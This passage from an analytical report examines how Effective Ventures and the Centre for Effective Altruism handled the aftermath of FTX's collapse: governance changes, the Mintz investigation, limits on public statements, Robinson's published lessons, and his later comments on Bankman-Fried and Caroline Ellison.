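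This partly reversed the decentralisation that Robinson had promised in 2023. Groups that compete with CEA might now have to ask CEA for a grant, and he and his co-authors acknowledged that the fund managers could be biased in CEA's favour. They restricted each fund's donations to that fund and ruled out spending them on CEA's running costs, but argued that stability was worth the remaining risk. They were probably right for a project as small and complicated as EA Funds. The EA Funds case also shows that the burden on small projects was heavier than the 2023 announcement had implied.

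The merger went ahead on 1 July 2025, but the exit from EV did not, so the two became one project inside EV. In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) reported that it now aimed to leave EV in "early- to mid-2026". It had meanwhile taken over Trajan House, EV's Oxford office, and nine members of EV's central operations team.

A reader asked why CEA should leave EV if it was the only project left. CEA replied that it wanted a structure designed for one independent organisation. For example, EV needed a chief executive in each country, while the new CEA would need only one. Jeff Kaufman had asked in January 2023 why EV could not have a single chief executive. CEA's reply was reasonable, but its case for leaving was narrower than the one Robinson had made in 2023, because no other projects remained that could put CEA at risk or disagree with it about risk.

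The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) probably left Effective Ventures (EV) between spring and autumn 2026. In April, CEA's website still described it as an EV project. By late November, its *Meet the team* page listed a separate board of three people, two fewer than Robinson had planned and none of them EV trustees. The page also mentioned an employee's earlier work on "the CEA spin-out from Effective Ventures", but it gives no date for the exit and does not confirm that the legal transfer is complete. Robinson was still in charge of CEA in November, when he spoke to AFP for eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

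EV still existed after its original two-year timetable had passed. Open Charities' *Effective Ventures Foundation* showed EV UK as a registered charity in May 2026, and EV's website still listed Robinson as chief executive of EV US in June and Gledhill as chief executive of EV UK in August. EV UK's trustees expected it to wind down "in 2026 or beyond" and had already stopped preparing its accounts on a going-concern basis.

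## What Robinson said about the lessons, and what stayed private

Shortly after FTX collapsed, and before Robinson arrived, EV hired the law firm Mintz to investigate what its people had known about FTX. While EV was rewriting its rules, Mintz reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents and interviewed dozens of people. It finished in September 2023 and found no evidence that anyone at EV, including employees, project leaders and trustees, had known of the fraud.

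### What Mintz was looking for

According to Robinson's October 2024 account, people at EV wanted the investigation for different reasons. They needed the facts to defend the charities, because they did not know what the FTX estate might sue over or what their colleagues had done. EV UK wanted to show the Charity Commission that it was looking for its own faults. EV's leaders wanted to know whether anyone had taken part in wrongdoing or done anything else that should affect whether they held influential positions.

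Robinson published the finding on 13 December 2023, in the post that announced the settlements. A reader asked whether Mintz could confirm it independently. Jason Halperin, who had led the investigation, replied the next day that Robinson's statements about the results were "100% true and accurate". Halperin had spent 11 years as a federal prosecutor in the office that prosecuted Bankman-Fried. He pointed out that Bankman-Fried's colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh had testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew about the fraud.

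Halperin was working for EV, and he confirmed Robinson's summary without adding findings. The testimony is more independent, but it too concerns only who knew about the fraud. A trustee could have known nothing about missing customer deposits and still have ignored warnings that Bankman-Fried was dishonest or reckless. Time magazine reported that people had repeatedly warned leaders of the movement about him years before the collapse. The published finding does not address those warnings. Mintz may well have heard about them, since EV wanted to know about more than crimes, but EV has not said that it did.

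Robinson acknowledged in December 2023 that knowledge of criminal activity was not the only concern. He gave two reasons for publishing nothing more: a report could reveal what people had told the investigators in confidence, and it could waive legal privilege, the rule that keeps lawyer-client communications from an opponent.

He repeated both reasons in October 2024. By then EV had settled with the estate and the Charity Commission had closed its inquiry, so privilege mattered less, although someone else could still have sued. Confidentiality is a good reason to keep interviews private, but it does not explain why EV could not say, without naming anyone, whether its trustees had received warnings and what they did about them. EV's lawyers may have feared that even a short answer would put the privilege at risk, but Robinson did not discuss this.

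### The demand for a public inquiry

Some people in the movement wanted an investigation that covered more than EV, with public findings. Tyrone-Jay Barugh proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum that EV, Open Philanthropy and the research group Rethink Priorities hire an independent investigator to find out whether leading figures had known about the fraud. Rob Bensinger later asked on the forum why the movement had not done an investigation and postmortem.

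Rebecca Kagan also wanted a public inquiry. When she resigned from the EV US board in April 2023, *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* reported that she planned to say more about her disagreements with the boards. She published her own post about leaving a year later, on 3 April 2024. That July, an anonymous Forum user again called for an independent investigation, this time into how the movement's leaders had handled Bankman-Fried and FTX.

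Robinson answered at length in October 2024. He thought people wanted an inquiry for two main purposes, and he doubted that it would achieve either. Some wanted to rebuild trust by finding out who had known what and when, so that the community could limit the power of anyone who had behaved badly. Others wanted to improve the movement's institutions, perhaps through a "blameless postmortem" like those used in aviation, which look for faults in a system instead of culprits.

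He first argued that an investigation would reveal little new. Courts and journalists had already examined FTX closely, and some people who asked him for an investigation did not know how much was public. Anything new would have to come from people who risked lawsuits or public criticism by talking. They would probably ask for anonymity, so an investigator could publish only vague, anonymous findings, which would not convince anyone who was already suspicious.

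He also thought no investigator would satisfy everyone. Sceptics would not trust someone from EV, CEA or another established EA organisation, while an outsider would struggle to understand the community and reach conclusions it found convincing. An inquiry would also be expensive. Legal fees for Mintz and related work had come to more than $750,000, not counting the time EV's staff spent on it. Robinson conceded that the chances of success might be higher than he thought, and that some people would want to try even if the chances were low.

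The argument about anonymity is convincing if the aim is to identify untrustworthy people, but it is much weaker against a blameless postmortem, which does not need names. An investigator could report that a warning reached a board, that the board had no procedure for handling it, and that nobody followed it up. Other charities could learn from that. Dozens of people had also talked to Mintz, so at least some witnesses were willing to cooperate in private.

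Robinson's doubts about outsiders are hard to reconcile with his argument elsewhere that EA organisations rely too much on insiders. The Charity Commission had no background in the movement, yet it identified faults at EV UK, including several that Robinson also described. A private investigator would lack the Commission's legal powers to demand documents. That is a reason to expect less from a private inquiry, but it doesn't show that only insiders could understand the results.

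$750,000 is a lot for a charity to spend on lawyers, but little compared with the projects' combined budget or the tens of millions of dollars they had just lost. Robinson was also not a neutral judge of the cost, since he ran two of the organisations that a wider inquiry would have examined.

In a footnote, he also worried that if errors of judgement were publicised, people would read too much into them and decision-makers would become too cautious. But he thought the public should know if someone had knowingly contributed to fraud, though he said he had seen no such evidence beyond what was already public about Bankman-Fried and his inner circle.

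### The limits on public statements

From November 2022, EV required staff and board members to get central approval before saying anything publicly about FTX, including in Forum posts and on podcasts. Shakeel Hashim, then CEA's head of communications, told Forum readers about the restrictions that month. EV relaxed them slightly in late December and considerably more in February 2023.

| Date | Subjects that needed approval |
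|---|---|
| November and December 2022 | Anything related to FTX |
| From February 2023 | EV's relationship with FTX, and EV's legal structure |
| October 2024 | Details of the FTX settlement, its legal implications for EV and other grantees, and EV's legal structure |

EV had adopted this policy before Robinson arrived, and he was not its main author. He mostly deferred to colleagues who knew more about it, though he later thought that deferring might have been a mistake. When he did look into their reasoning, he moved closer to their view.

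EV's lawyers had advised strongly and repeatedly against public statements. The FTX estate's lawyers were paid to recover as much money as they could and had no reason to read a careless sentence charitably. Even a simple question like how much FTX money EV had took a long time to answer, because staff had to work out which charity had received each payment, whether money from Alameda counted, how much the projects had already spent, and what had happened to grants that FTX had promised but not yet paid.

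The projects also shared the legal risk, so EV set its rules with the more cautious projects in mind. CEA might have wanted to talk about FTX because its work depended on the community's trust, but projects that had little to do with the community would have gained nothing from talking about it.

Legal privilege made it hard to explain the situation even to staff. EV US and EV UK each had to work out what they could safely tell their employees and each other, and how both countries' laws applied. British law protects fewer communications than American law, but Americans are more likely to sue. EV feared that a document shared between the charities would get only the weaker British protection while exposing them to American lawsuits. Some people at EV came to believe that the first advice they received about privilege was wrong.

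Will MacAskill, then a trustee of EV UK, was the best-known person affected. He tried several times to post about FTX, but EV's lawyers strongly advised the charity not to let him, partly because of the Mintz investigation. Robinson thought a personal lawyer would probably have given MacAskill the same advice, although MacAskill might have chosen to take the risk. In April 2024, 17 months after the collapse, MacAskill discussed his relationship with Bankman-Fried in a podcast interview. In *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal*, Greenberg (2024) also asked him what should have been red flags.

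Robinson wrote that the policy "seriously worsened" the community's attempts to understand what had happened, harmed many people connected to EV and contributed to a loss of trust in the movement's leaders. But he was "very unsure" whether adopting it was a mistake, because it might have protected people from undeserved lawsuits and settlements. EV's leaders had little legal experience and no time to form their own view of the advice.

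That position is reasonable for the first few weeks, but how long the policy lasted is harder to defend, and Robinson mostly did not defend it. He and his colleagues were fairly confident at the time that the policy was too strict. When they pressed the lawyers for their reasoning, they often found the advice too broad, but they were too busy to do this often. They also kept underestimating how long the legal proceedings would take. After EV loosened the rules, some staff still stayed quiet because they were confused or scared.

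EV's clearest mistake seems to be that it didn't explain the policy better in public, since it could have described the rules without revealing anything about FTX. Kagan and Owen Cotton-Barratt had intended to write more about the policy, but both soon resigned from their boards. Robinson meant to finish their drafts but put the task aside for more urgent work.

### The seven lessons

In December 2023 Robinson promised to share what he had learned, but gave no date and warned that it would not be his first piece of writing at CEA. The 34-page account appeared on 28 October 2024. He wrote it with help from more than a dozen people but said the views were his own.

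Its seven lessons are mainly about management. Organisations should take governance and legal compliance seriously. They should decide how much risk they are willing to take and tell the people affected. They should also value experience more, choose outside lawyers carefully, prepare for crises, communicate early, and hire enough people before they need them.

EV struggled with the last two. For most of Robinson's time in the job, nobody was clearly responsible for EV's overall communications strategy. When he was deciding whether to take the post in late December 2022, someone told him they were about to have their first day off since FTX collapsed. In early 2023 a member of the crisis team left during a quiet spell, wrongly believing the work was nearly over, and several new problems arose almost immediately. Some colleagues had argued that EV was too busy to recruit, but Robinson later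 thought it should have let some problems get worse in order to hire.

The most disputed lesson was that EA organisations undervalue experience compared with intelligence and "value alignment", meaning agreement with the movement's aims. Robinson did not think the same balance suited every job. At Open Philanthropy, researchers who chose between causes needed to share its values, because those values determined what they recommended. Accountants do not need to share them, but they do need years of training, which a clever generalist cannot replace by reasoning from first principles. Legal work falls between these two cases. He recommended having an in-house lawyer who understands the organisation's aims and can question outside specialists. Those specialists need expertise more than shared values.

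A colleague replied that he had once believed this too and had pushed EV to hire more outside experts. To support his case, he made a spreadsheet of every major problem he knew EV had faced and whether experts from outside the movement had helped. He found that they did worse than insiders about as often as they did better. A second colleague had tried the same exercise and got similarly mixed results.

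Robinson answered that their views might be compatible. He wanted EV and similar organisations to value expertise more than they did, because they had gone to an extreme. He agreed that shared values and general intelligence matter more in some cases, but it was hard to know in advance which ones. This position is sensible, but it makes the lesson much less useful in practice, because a manager filling a post needs to know which kind of case it is.

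Another reader raised a better objection to the spreadsheet. If EV brought in experts only after insiders had created a problem, the experts were working with systems that did not suit them, so their record is weak evidence of what would have happened if EV had hired them earlier. Neither colleague listed the cases in his comment, so readers could not check how often this had happened. Robinson's own career partly counts against his lesson, because he was a generalist from within the movement and his knowledge of EA helped make him hard to replace.

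His advice about lawyers came from the same period. EV's outside lawyers varied widely in quality, and EV had chosen them in a hurry. Changing them partway through a complicated case would have been slow and expensive, since new lawyers would have had to learn the case. Robinson thought charities should vet a law firm as carefully as they would a senior employee, and preferably work with several firms before a crisis so that they know whom to call. This is probably his most useful advice for other charities, because so much of EV's silence rested on legal advice that its own executives came to doubt.

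Robinson also argued that people focus too much on responding to crises and too little on preparing for them. He spent surprisingly little time on matters directly tied to FTX, such as the settlement, and far more on problems that the collapse had exposed or made worse, such as finding new trustees and executives. He described the missing policies as a "legal debt" that EV had to pay off quickly and expensively. He suggested that organisations keep a register of possible risks and decide deliberately which ones to prepare for. Better preparation would have made EV's crisis cheaper and shorter, though it would not have removed the estate's claim to the 2022 donations.

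Robinson left out the cultural lessons for the movement. He agreed they were important but said writing about them would take an immense amount of time and delay the post further. Instead, he linked to dozens of posts by other people. The omission matters because many of the hardest questions about FTX are cultural, such as why so many people admired Bankman-Fried and whether anyone felt able to object.

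### What he has said about Bankman-Fried and FTX

Robinson has said little publicly about Bankman-Fried himself. In December 2023 he condemned fraud and the actions for which Bankman-Fried was convicted, in a single sentence. Around the time of the sentencing in March 2024, he published an op-ed headlined "Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who wasn't", which drew attention to the movement's reforms. Forum readers argued over whether the headline meant that Bankman-Fried had never been an effective altruist, had stopped being one, or had not been a true one. The claim that he had never been one would be hard to defend, given his early donations and his job at CEA. One reader pointed out that Robinson might not have written the headline.

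Robinson went further in *Grit, humility and courage* (2024), his opening talk at a conference in Boston that November. He told more than 700 people that Bankman-Fried's fraud had victimised many in the community, but that the crisis had also exposed wider weaknesses in it. He said the movement had made mistakes before and after the collapse that left it less resilient, and he doubted that people would ever agree on what went wrong. He recalled that at the height of FTX's popularity many people acted as if money were unlimited, and that a month after its collapse some of the same people seemed to think effective altruism was finished.

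In the same talk, Robinson said that "nobody at EV knew about the fraud". Mintz had found no evidence that anyone knew, which is a weaker claim. Robinson was more careful in his written account, published days earlier, where he said the investigation made him confident that nobody knew.

Robinson's strongest statement came almost two years later, after a charity hired one of the people convicted over FTX. *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026), published on 11 September 2026, announced that Ellison, the former chief executive of Alameda, would help develop Manifund's funding platform and research how to direct donations. She had been working there since July under the pseudonym "Carol". Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, wrote that he felt indebted to FTX's Future Fund, though he had also lost out as an FTX user. He argued that Ellison had admitted her faults, worked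 to repay creditors and served her prison sentence. *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026) reported that the appointment had caused a stir.

Writing on the Forum as head of CEA, Robinson criticised the decision. He said he believed in second chances, but thought Ellison had moved from prison to an influential job in philanthropy far too quickly to have earned the community's trust. CEA would not give anyone with a recent conviction for financial fraud a finance job, he wrote, and it would stop giving Manifund a platform at its events for the foreseeable future. He said he had seen projects at EV lose tens of millions of dollars and years of work because of FTX. One lesson he took was that "we, as a community, extended trust too easily and too fast".

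This is the kind of cultural lesson he left out in 2024, but it does not explain who trusted Bankman-Fried too easily or what they knew about him at the time.

When AFP interviewed Robinson for an article that eNCA published on 9 November 2026, he talked mostly about how the public saw effective altruism. AFP wrote that FTX's collapse had badly damaged the movement, but quoted nothing from him about FTX or Bankman-Fried. "We're on an up right now," he said, pointing to attendance at a conference in New York the month before. CEA had reported in *Building sustainable momentum* that participation in its programmes grew by 20 to 25 percent in 2025, after moderate declines in the previous two years.
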